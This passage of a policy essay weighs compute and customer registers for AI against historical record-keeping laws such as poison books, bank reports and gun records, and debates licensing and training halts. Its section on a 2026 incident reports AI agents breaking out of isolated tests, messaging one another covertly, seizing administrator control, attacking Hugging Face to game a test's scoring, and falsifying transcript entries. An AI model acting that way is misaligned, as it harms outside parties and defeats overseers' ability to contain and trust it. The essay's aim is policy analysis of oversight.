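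Registration would also make it difficult to publish a model anonymously. McKernon and colleagues would require every developer of a covered model to have a legally recognisable entity with a registered address. A developer might want to stay anonymous because an employer would object, or because the model answers questions that the developer's government does not want asked. Putting the printer's name on publications, which Sidgwick approved of, carried the same danger. People can have good reasons for anonymity however courts settle the separate question of whether publishing weights counts as speech.

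The argument that registration reveals little new is convincing for the largest models, because a developer who spends $200 million on chips is already known to a cloud provider or chip seller, and probably to a bank. It is less convincing for a biological model that costs $200,000, and it will weaken for the largest models as computing gets cheaper.

The other reply is that the registry could keep the name confidential, much as Hadfield and colleagues would protect trade secrets while sharing other information publicly. That would protect a publisher from rivals and angry strangers, but not from the government that holds the list. New York and Illinois also publish the names of the developers that register.

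## Who holds the records and who may read them

A confidential registry protects a developer from its rivals, but the officials who keep it can still read every entry. Officials were less likely to misuse Mill's poison book, because a constable had little reason to read it at the shop until somebody died. If the law had also made druggists send the Home Office a copy of every entry each week, an official could have looked up any buyer in the country for any reason, and Mill's warning about preventive powers would have applied.

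For half a century, American banks have kept some records themselves and sent others to the government, so their experience is the best available evidence of what happens when sellers start sending their records to the government.

### What banks keep and what they send

Rules under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 make banks keep certain records, including copies of customers' cheques, in case investigators need them. These records stay at the bank, as the arsenic book stayed in the shop. The act also let the Treasury demand reports, and since 1972 banks have had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. Since 1996 they have also sent the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) suspicious activity reports about customers whose behaviour looks criminal. The counterparts of these three duties in AI policy are the cloud provider's customer records, the compute threshold,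 and the reports on high-risk customers that Egan and Heim proposed.

A bankers' association, a bank and several depositors challenged the rules, but the Supreme Court upheld them six to three in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). The Court did not decide whether the domestic cash reports violated depositors' rights, because none of the depositors who sued had shown that a report would cover him. Justice Douglas, dissenting, objected that the government would also find similar reports from bookshops, hardware shops and drugstores useful, a point close to one Mill had made about crime prevention.

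*United States v. Miller* (1976) concerned records that stay at the bank. Federal agents investigating an untaxed whiskey distillery used defective subpoenas to get copies of a suspect's cheques and deposit slips from two banks, which did not tell him. The Court held, seven to two, that he could not object under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. It reasoned that the papers belonged to the banks and that he had chosen to reveal his affairs to them.

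Congress thought this left customers too exposed. Its Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978 generally makes federal agencies tell a customer when they want his records and gives him a chance to object in court. But the act exempts reports that the law requires banks to send the government without being asked.

### How much use the reports are

Banks filed about 81,000 suspicious activity reports in 1997. In the 2023 fiscal year, according to FinCEN, banks and other financial businesses filed about 4.6 million, along with 20.8 million cash reports. At ten minutes each, reading all the suspicious activity reports would take about 770,000 hours, which is a year's work for more than 400 people, and FinCEN employs about 300.

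Most reports therefore sit in a database until an investigator searches for a name. GAO found in *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) that law enforcement agencies had accessed about 5 per cent of the cash reports filed over the previous decade. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, surveyed 19 members for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018) and found that the police followed up a median of 4 per cent of suspicious activity reports. The true figure is probably higher, because the institute wants lighter duties for banks and the police can use a report without contacting the bank.

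Investigators value the system more than these percentages suggest. In *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), GAO estimated that 72 per cent of investigators at six federal agencies had used the reports between 2015 and 2018. This is consistent with the percentages above, because a detective who searches for a suspect's name needs only a few reports out of millions. Nobody has shown how many investigations would have failed without the reports.

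Low use does not in itself count against a register, since hardly anyone would have read most entries in a poison book either. But a curious official can find an unread report at the Treasury with a single search, while an entry in a shop's book is out of the official's reach.

The reports can also affect customers whom the police never investigate. Regulators punish banks for missing a suspicious customer but hardly ever for reporting an innocent one, so banks report when in doubt. They also close accounts, and GAO estimated in 2018 that about 80 per cent of banks along the Mexican border had done so because of money-laundering risk. The law forbids a bank to tell a customer that it has reported him, so he may lose his account without learning why. Cloud providers would have similar reasons to report too much and to drop customers who seemed risky, and a register could lead them to refuse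 people whom no official had decided to refuse.

### How the purposes grew

Congress first justified the bank records as useful for criminal, tax and regulatory investigations. After the September 2001 attacks, the Patriot Act added counterterrorism intelligence to these purposes and required banks to verify new customers' identities. Each step had a serious reason, but together they turned a law about cash and secret foreign accounts into a general source of information on anyone with a bank account.

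Inflation extended the law further without a vote. The $10,000 reporting threshold that the Treasury set in 1972 was worth about $73,000 in 2023 prices, so ordinary purchases such as a used car can now trigger a report. A fixed compute threshold would likewise cover more activity as chips get cheaper. Officials can also lower a threshold directly, as the Treasury did in March 2025 when it temporarily cut the figure to $200 for businesses that transfer money or cash cheques in 30 postal districts near the Mexican border.

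Some uses have been political or unauthorised. In 2024 the Republican staff of a House committee reported that, after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, federal officials had sent banks material suggesting they search payment records for terms such as "MAGA". The police had real offenders to find, but such a search would also have picked up people who had merely supported a candidate. A FinCEN official went to prison for leaking more than 2,000 suspicious activity reports to a journalist. The leak exposed private customers, but it also showed that banks had kept moving money for clients they had reported.

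### The libertarian case against AI registers

Libertarian writers expect the same growth in AI. Thierer (2024), a researcher at the R Street Institute, warned of an "all-out war on computation" in a collection of posts dating back to 2023. He thinks people who fear a hypothetical catastrophe from powerful AI are inviting a more realistic one, authoritarian control over computing and science. He mostly objected to licences, new agencies and global controls rather than records, but a government that wanted such control would first need to know who had the computing power.

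Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, which promotes new technologies, objects to thresholds and identity checks. In the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* (2025), he argues that both give agencies wide discretion over who may use computing power. He would punish fraud and harassment rather than regulate the tools. His British example is weak, because Britain requires age checks for pornography and some other material, not identification from everyone who goes online.

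Barkley's rule of punishing conduct is a weaker objection to Mill's register than he might think, since the register helps the police find the person to punish. His stronger argument is that an agency with discretion to set the threshold, decide who looks suspicious and read the results can start pressing sellers to turn people away without any further law.

Libertarians also worry that such rules will favour large firms. Thierer credits the success of American technology companies partly to the country's rejection of rules "captured by old players", and Victorian pharmacists used poison laws to protect their trade. In GAO's 2020 study of banks, compliance cost about 2 per cent of operating expenses at the three smallest banks examined and under 1 per cent at the three largest. A small cloud provider that had to check every customer would face a similar disadvantage.

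The danger is smaller for a notice that only the biggest developers must send. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock 2026) estimates that the Commerce Department's abandoned proposal would have made about five companies send one email every few months. None of those companies objected to the basic idea, though OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to the details. Winter and Bullock take this as a sign that the burden was light. It could also mean that large firms were comfortable with rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet, but the smaller rivals had nothing to file under this rule. Its identity checks would have been a bigger concern for them.

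### Right-to-compute laws

Montana turned the libertarian view into law when its governor signed the Right to Compute Act on 16 April 2025, according to the Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). The Montana Legislature's *Right to compute* (2025) requires any government action that restricts the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. According to Barkley's testimony in the Abundance Institute's *Support for H.B. 392* (2025), Montana defines such an interest as one of the highest order that the state cannot achieve by less restrictive means. The listed examples include fraud and AI in critical infrastructure.

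By this definition, a state that wanted to license computing would have to explain why a register would not do, which is close to Mill's reasoning about the doctor's certificate. It is less clear whether the law limits registers at all, because a rule that records every customer and refuses none may not "restrict" anyone's use. The act rests on property and free expression, which record-keeping alone hardly affects. According to the New Hampshire Liberty Alliance's *HB1124 (2026) Compare Changes* (2026), New Hampshire's version also relied on the state constitution's right to privacy, which would have been a better basis for objecting to records.

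No other state appears to have followed Montana so far. Most of the bills draw on a model by the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group, according to LSSC's *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* (2026), a critical survey by a centre that defends local lawmaking. The measures had reached these points:

| State | Measure | Position |
|---|---|---|
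| Montana | Statute | In force since 2025 |
| New Hampshire | Constitutional amendment | Failed |
| New Hampshire | Bill | Sent for further study in 2026, did not become law |
| Ohio | Bill | Approved by a House committee in June 2026, no vote by the full House by mid-August |
| Virginia | Bill | Put off in February 2026 and listed as dead |
| South Carolina | Bill | In a House committee in March 2026 |
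| Idaho | Bill | Failed in committee |

Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) gives the outcome of the New Hampshire bill, and FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* (2025) records the committee's approval in Ohio. LSSC points out that most of the bills define a government action broadly enough to include a fee, a condition or a test. A court might therefore treat even a compulsory signature as a restriction. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* reports critics' fear that the laws would mainly benefit large companies by making it harder for towns to regulate their data centres. Large firms can thus benefit from a ban on regulation as well as from regulation. State laws also cannot restrain the federal government, the source of most proposals for customer checks and compute reports.

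### Records as a way to avoid bans

Winter and Bullock answer the libertarians by arguing that officials who learn about a danger late will be more likely to overreact, and that a well-informed government can respond more narrowly. This was roughly Mill's case for the poison book, because a Parliament that could not trace poisoners would have been tempted to stop people buying poison. Winter and Bullock also think that agencies need years to learn how to handle sensitive information.

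Leicht's *Locked Down*, a 2026 essay on the American state's growing control over AI, gives some support to each side. He describes the sudden export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 as an overreaction by an administration that felt left out, so regular reports might have calmed officials. But he also expects that once the National Security Agency sees new models before anyone else, it will realise it can intervene, and that it might delay a release by taking longer over its tests.

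Which effect is stronger probably depends on who reads the reports. An office that can read the reports but cannot stop a release has nothing to gain from delay. Leicht mentions the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents and can compel evidence but does not regulate anyone. A similar body for AI could receive developers' reports but would have to persuade someone else to ban anything. The separation would be imperfect because the findings could still alarm a minister into acting.

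Another reply to the libertarians is that private companies can also threaten liberty. AI companies already know what millions of people ask them, and cloud providers know who rents their chips. Without a legal duty to keep or disclose records, a company can hold detailed information about the public while revealing almost nothing about itself. Mill's warning about oppression by society would then apply to the handful of companies that control the most capable models.

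This reply is a much stronger argument for records about large developers than for records about their customers. A company with $500 million in revenue has trade secrets to protect but no private life, unlike a student who asks a model about her depression. Winter and Bullock also want to protect employees who tell the government about serious dangers, as a further check on the companies. California's law protects only employees whose job involves assessing or managing catastrophic risks, while a federal bill from Senator Grassley would cover any employee of an AI company who reports a substantial and specific danger.

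### Who should keep the record

The first choice is whether the seller or the state holds the records. American gun law shows that records kept by sellers can work on a large scale. The Firearm Owners Protection Act of 1986 bars federal agencies from making rules that create a national registry of guns or gun owners, so licensed dealers keep the sale forms. When the police recover a gun, federal staff contact the maker, then the wholesaler, then the shop, until they identify the first buyer. They handle more than 600,000 such requests a year. Because each search starts from a particular gun, compiling a list of all gun owners this way would be slow.

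Having sellers keep the records suits compute for the same reason, provided that a crime leads investigators to a provider. It fails when the warning sign is a buyer's total across several sellers, as with cold medicine. It also creates a problem that druggists' books did not, because some of the largest cloud providers develop AI models themselves. A customer's description of its project would be valuable to them, so the law should bar a provider's AI staff from reading it and bar the provider from selling it.

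Government custody makes most sense for the short notices that a few large developers send about their own training runs, since a firm that owns its chips has no seller to keep the records. Winter and Bullock doubt that American state governments can keep detailed reports secure, which is an argument for a federal office.

Records kept by many separate businesses tend to end up in one central collection. When a gun dealer closes, its forms go to the federal firearms bureau, which held more than 900 million of them by 2021. The bureau stores most of them as images that staff cannot search by a buyer's name, and this limit is now a large part of the difference between the collection and a registry. Cloud companies also close and merge, and a law that did not provide for this would leave the records with whoever bought the company. A growing government copy that the original law did not provide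 for would be one sign of failure.

### Access, purpose and deletion

*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) is the closest American case to Mill's poison register. The city made hotels record each guest's name, address, vehicle, payment and dates of stay, keep the records for 90 days, and show them to any police officer on demand. A hotelkeeper who refused could go to jail for up to six months. The Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule by five votes to four because hotels could not have a neutral person review the demand before facing punishment. The justices did not question the duty to keep the records.

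A similar rule would work for providers of compute and AI models, and it would hinder the police little when they have a real suspect. But *Patel* protects the hotel, and under *Miller* the guest generally cannot object. A cloud company that wants government contracts might not contest a demand for a customer's records, so the customer should have a right to object as well, as bank customers have had since 1978. However, in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Court required a warrant for a week or more of phone location records held by a phone company, and it might treat a person's questions to a chatbot the same way.

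Court approval can become a formality. From 2006 a secret court approved orders that gave the National Security Agency records of nearly all the calls some American phone companies handled. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reported in 2014 that it could not find a case in which this programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In 2015 Congress left the records with the phone companies and made the agency ask for them by a specific term, such as a phone number. An order that covers many people whom nobody suspects is a better sign of failure than a high approval rate, which may mean only that the police bring good requests.

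Any limit on what the records may be used for needs a list of offences short enough that people would notice an addition. Investigators might be allowed to search a compute register in cases involving large cyberattacks, weapons or deaths, but not for tax or immigration enforcement. Breaking the limit must have a consequence, such as courts refusing to admit evidence from a forbidden search, because officials will be strongly tempted to search the data once it exists. They will be able to point to a real criminal whom the rule protected. The history of bank reports suggests watching for new agencies gaining access and for amendments passed soon after a shocking crime.

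A deletion date protects people even if every other limit fails. Its drawback is easier to measure in gun sales than elsewhere. Federal law now requires the government to destroy the record of an approved background check within 24 hours, to prevent a registry. The government previously kept these records for up to 90 days. GAO found in 2002 that in six months the FBI had used them to start 235 attempts to recover guns from people who should not have passed, and that it could not have made 228 of those attempts with next-day deletion.

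Poison sellers would probably need to keep their records for only a year or two, since Madeleine Smith made all three of her purchases within about five weeks of the death. Harm from an AI model, however, could surface long after its training. A sensible compromise is to keep a company's name and total compute for many years and delete individuals' identity papers and stated purposes much sooner. These limits need watching because they can be extended. American gun dealers could once destroy sale forms after 20 years, but since 2022 they have had to keep them for as long as they are in business.

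### Notice, published counts and expiry

A person who is told that officials have read his entry can correct a mistake or complain. Notice would also have helped the bank customers who lost their accounts without being given a reason. A judge can delay notice during an investigation to avoid warning criminals. But if judges delay nearly every notice, and renew the delays until everyone has forgotten the case, the notice requirement no longer protects people.

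Published counts let outsiders judge the system without seeing anyone's entry, if the government publishes the right ones. Under the phone-records law of 2015, the intelligence agencies reported only 40 targets in 2017, but they collected more than 534 million call records, many of them duplicates. The number of targets alone would have made the programme look tiny. An AI register should therefore publish the number of requests, customers affected, refusals, and requests that led to a charge. Leicht's warning about classified information applies to these counts too, because an intelligence agency that holds the records can also keep the counts secret.

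If the law has an expiry date, the government must defend it again with evidence to renew it. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that regulations are hard to change once adopted and that most of their proposals would be redundant if AI progress stalled. Both are good reasons to let the duties lapse unless a legislature renews them. But an office that might close in three years will struggle to recruit experts. The government could keep the office and let only the power to demand customers' records expire.

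Congress set an expiry date for the Patriot Act section used to collect the phone records, then extended it repeatedly before letting it lapse in March 2020. An expiry date does no good if a legislature renews a register inside a large spending bill without asking how many crimes the register has helped to solve.

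## When a record comes too late

Counting solved crimes is a fair way to judge a poison register, because each conviction may discourage the next poisoner. Mill's register works by making punishment likely. It does much less when no punishment could match the harm, when the offender has no reason to fear punishment, or when nobody meant any harm.

### Harms and offenders that punishment cannot answer

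In the earlier calculation, a register stopped a would-be murderer by raising his expected penalty above his gain. This works only if the penalty can be large enough. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion plans a project that will earn it $5 billion but carries a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion. A court could take no more than the developer owns, so the expected penalty is 1 per cent of $100 billion, or $1 billion. Even if a register guaranteed that investigators would identify the developer, the developer would still gain $4 billion on average from the project.

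The threat of prison might deter an AI company's managers more than a fine would deter the company. But unlike a poisoner, who knows what arsenic does, a manager may sincerely believe the chance of disaster is one in a million, and so have little reason to fear prison.

A bomber who means to die with his victims has no reason to fear a record of his purchases. The poison registers had the same weakness with people who bought arsenic to kill themselves. A record may still lead the police to the bomber's suppliers and helpers, who usually intend to survive, so it may deter some of them. Records are less useful against a hacker employed by his own government, because American police could learn his name and never be able to arrest him. Someone who runs a copied open-weight model on his own computer may not appear in any record.

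### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot" and acknowledges that no human directed the dangerous actions.

The models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks step by step with little supervision. OpenAI had meant to keep them off the internet and, in these tests, apart from one another. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

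The agents were taking a test of hacking skill, and some of its tasks may have had no solution. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, and those made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, while OpenAI puts more weight on a search for solutions. On either account the agents were trying to cheat, but they gained nothing, because they already had answers that would have passed and were trying to get round a check that OpenAI's scoring did not include.

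A register of compute customers would have shown OpenAI's name and a truthful purpose, such as testing its own models, and neither would have alarmed an official. The druggist's questions are useful against a buyer who has something to hide, but OpenAI was a well-known developer doing what it said it was doing. A registry that required an entry before public release would also have missed the main model, since OpenAI never intended to release it.

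The case resembles that of the Bradford peppermints in 1858, when the assistant did not know that he was selling arsenic. But carelessness can be punishable even when nobody intends harm, and the threat of punishment may make a company more careful. Lotz (2026) reported in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that a public interest law group sued OpenAI in September 2026, arguing that the company is responsible for its agents' conduct. California sued the company too on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI tested models that it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

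The penalties may be too small to change much. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* puts them at $2,500 per violation for each of two defendants. California alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each of 80 episodes as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, about the value of the AI usage credits METR spent on its investigation. A different count could produce a much larger sum, and the state also wants an order that would change how OpenAI works.

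### What the logs did for the investigation

Records did help to establish what had happened, but they were logs of computer activity, not lists of customers. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it did not yet know which model was behind the attack, but it had reconstructed the sequence in hours from a log of more than 17,000 events. The next day OpenAI got in touch as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected its data.

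On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI staff to investigate unusual activity by the agents. The next day they found Hugging Face login credentials in files the agents had saved. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and that its own inquiry had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. Each company held part of the evidence, and comparing it connected the two investigations. This is close to what Bentham wanted from preappointed evidence, although neither company had kept its logs with this event in mind.

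A customer register would have added little here, but it could matter a lot in a similar case involving an obscure firm. If the attack had come from rented machines, investigators might have had only a server's address, and they could have used the provider's register to find out who was renting it.

Agents can also tamper with the evidence, which a Victorian poisoner could hardly do once the druggist had put the register away. METR estimated that about 7 per cent of the agent transcripts it examined contained falsified entries. The falsifications it found were small trials and easy to spot, but it could not rule out more skilful ones. It also had so much to read that it relied on AI for most of the analysis, using GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR noticed no lies in that analysis, but was not confident that it would have noticed them. A log the law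 relies on should therefore be kept on a system the agents under test cannot alter, and someone should check a sample of it by hand.

OpenAI had information that could have stopped the attack. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and security staff traced the activity to the hacking test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal system. OpenAI took that system offline, made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July. The agents began compromising Hugging Face's systems on 11 July.

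METR now wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to have the worst ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. That would help explain why agents misbehave, but it would stop an attack only if someone had the authority and the will to act on the log in time.

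### Early warning as a separate aim

A government might have acted on the June alert if it had received it. If the alert had counted as a reportable incident under state law, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, the second day of the compromise. New York's 72-hour rule, which does not start until January 2027, would have required a report by 30 June, eleven days before the compromise began. To act on that report, an official would still have had to see more danger in the alert than OpenAI's own staff did.

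Mill does not discuss giving officials early warning of a dangerous project, which is a different aim from deterring a buyer and needs a different record. A register meant to deter must record the buyer's name and stated purpose, but no one has to read it until there is a crime. For early warning, officials need a description of the project, and someone competent has to read it promptly. The developer's fear of punishment matters less here, since the developer may be honest but mistaken about the risk.

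Early warning easily meets the part of Mill's test that concerns lawful users, because a short notice would not make a large developer give up a project. But it fails as the kind of register Mill describes, which must also hinder offenders, because a notice that a company is about to train a model puts no obstacle in a poisoner's way.

Mill's remark that guarding against accidents is "a proper office of public authority" offers a better defence. A town makes a quarry give notice before blasting so that it has time to close the road, not because it suspects the quarryman of a crime. The law can reasonably require similar notice from a developer whose tests could damage other people's computers.

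This defence has no obvious limit, since officials could always use earlier information about something. Winter and Bullock argue that governments should be ready to spend almost unlimited money on preparing for transformative AI, and that the only drawback worth worrying about is harm to innovation. On that reasoning, almost any demand for information would be acceptable if it left innovation alone. Mill, however, counted any unnecessary addition to government power as an evil in itself. Early warning therefore fits his views best when it covers only a few companies whose projects could seriously injure outsiders, and when the law specifies what an official may do after reading a notice. A notice is useless if the official has no power to act on it, and if the law leaves his powers unclear, a developer may feel that it has to obey any suggestion he makes.

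### What else Mill's text permits

Mill's reasoning about poisons used only for murder could support a ban on training a model built only to design weapons, but it is hard to decide which models meet that description. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, reported that they had changed drug-discovery software to seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within six hours the software generated about 40,000, some of them known chemical weapons. The altered program had much in common with the original, but only the altered one would be a plausible target for a ban.

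A ban on weapon-only models would burden hardly anyone except defensive laboratories. A legislature could exempt those laboratories, but somebody would have to decide which ones qualified, so the law would become a licensing system for them while remaining a ban for everybody else. The ban also wouldn't cover general-purpose models, including any that could give a criminal similar help.

Mill's permission to stop someone "evidently preparing to commit a crime" is awkward to apply to software, which cannot have a criminal purpose in the ordinary sense. His reasoning still applies, because an attack on someone's computers needs stopping whether a person or a program carries it out. By 5 July OpenAI's staff had direct evidence that agents in this test had seized control of a system. If a regulator had known that, Mill's principle would have allowed it to order OpenAI to stop the test until the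 company had contained the agents. The same evidence would not have justified stopping every other company's tests.

Mill's proposed restriction on a man convicted of drunken violence may be a closer fit. Mill thought that for such a man, getting drunk was itself "a crime against others". A court that found a developer responsible for an attack by its agents might likewise forbid it to test models with reduced safeguards unless an outside monitor was present. California's request for a court order against OpenAI could lead to something similar.

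According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), an OpenAI spokesman objected that the state appears to be singling the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Anthropic and Meta have both said that their systems hacked into places they should not have. Mill's restriction deliberately singles out a proven offender and leaves other drinkers alone. But if the same thing is happening across the industry, a general safety rule would be fairer and would protect more people. Major AI companies have signed a White House-organised agreement on responsible development, but it is not binding.

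Mill's discussion of accidents is the best basis in his work for a general rule. In his example, a traveller about to cross an unsafe bridge needs only a warning because the risk is his own. Hugging Face, however, had no say in whether OpenAI ran its tests. Warning the developer is not enough when strangers bear part of the risk, and Mill did not object in principle to making employers protect workers in dangerous trades.

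A safety rule could require a laboratory to isolate its tests, monitor them as they run and stop them automatically if agents escape. An automatic stop might have helped on 20 September 2026. According to California's complaint, OpenAI detected an escape within minutes that day, but the training run continued for another two hours. The rule would slow research somewhat. In its first statement on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI (2026) accepted that its new controls slowed research.

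The rule should govern the environment in which models run during tests, and should not require them to keep all their usual safeguards. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that the software and instructions it uses in ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold. But the original test was meant to show what the models could do without such protection, which a laboratory needs to know before it releases them.

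### The case for a licence or a halt

A safety rule for tests assumes that a laboratory can contain what it builds. People who want to stop frontier training, the training of the most capable models, doubt this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about AI for two decades, called in *Time* magazine in 2023 for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. He wanted a ceiling on training compute that would fall as methods improved, with no exception for governments or armies. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a narrower ban on developing superintelligence, AI that can outdo people at essentially all mental tasks, until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably".

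Others would accept a licence like those for medicines, which would let a company go ahead only after proving its system safe. Both groups can argue that Mill's preference for records depends on being able to learn from failure. Parliament could see that the Arsenic Act was working badly and pass a better law, but if the first serious failure of a very capable AI killed most people, there might be no parliament left to do the same.

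They can also answer Mill's objection to the medical certificate. He worried about the thousands of farmers and householders who needed arsenic, but only a few companies train the largest models, and a halt to new training would leave everyone free to use existing ones. The Hugging Face incident also strengthens their case. One of the richest laboratories in the world failed to contain its own agents after several warnings, and OpenAI expects other companies' models, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon.

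Opponents reply that a halt would burden far more people than the few companies it named. In Mill's terms, the buyers who would lose liberty include anyone who would have used a better model to study a disease or run a business. Winter and Bullock add that strict rules can themselves cause deaths. They blame excessive regulation of nuclear power for air pollution that has probably caused hundreds of thousands of early deaths. Advocates of a halt could accept this figure and still think it small compared with the loss they fear.

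Some scholars hold that if a catastrophe would be infinitely bad, even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock answer that the benefits might be just as large, since AI could prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. The argument also gives no way to distinguish a serious danger from a fanciful one, because a one-in-ten chance and a one-in-a-billion chance of infinite harm both produce an infinite expected loss. The disagreement is then over how likely the catastrophe is, and how speculative a risk can be and still justify state action.

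Winter and Bullock admit that nobody can establish scientifically whether the benefits of such AI would exceed its risks. They rely instead on the fact that new technologies have usually done more good than harm. That track record is reasonable evidence about most inventions but weak evidence against the risk of extinction, because only a civilisation that survived its technologies can look back on them.

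Their objection about enforcement is stronger. A halt in democratic countries would probably not stop research in authoritarian ones, so it might hand the lead to governments that care less about safety. It would also be hard to police at home, because better methods keep reducing the compute that a given capability requires. Yudkowsky proposed a falling ceiling to address the domestic problem and an international agreement to address the foreign one. He accepted that enforcing the agreement might mean destroying a data centre by airstrike, which suggests how much preventive power a real halt would need.

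A licence would need less force, but officials would have to judge safety in advance. METR had unusual access to OpenAI's records, spent six days on its premises and had only one week of events to explain, but it still called its answers preliminary. To opponents of licensing, this suggests that a safety certificate would mean little. Supporters can reply that if nobody can tell whether a system is safe, its developer should not be building it.

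Winter and Bullock suggest that rules can be written to take effect only after a specified trigger, a possible compromise. A legislature might decide now that compulsory licensing will begin after agents have escaped and done serious damage a certain number of times. Ordinary developers would bear no extra burden until then, and the state would have evidence of danger when it acted. However, this approach requires someone to count the escapes. At the time of California's lawsuit, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 losses of control, and the state alleges that it had admitted to more than 80.
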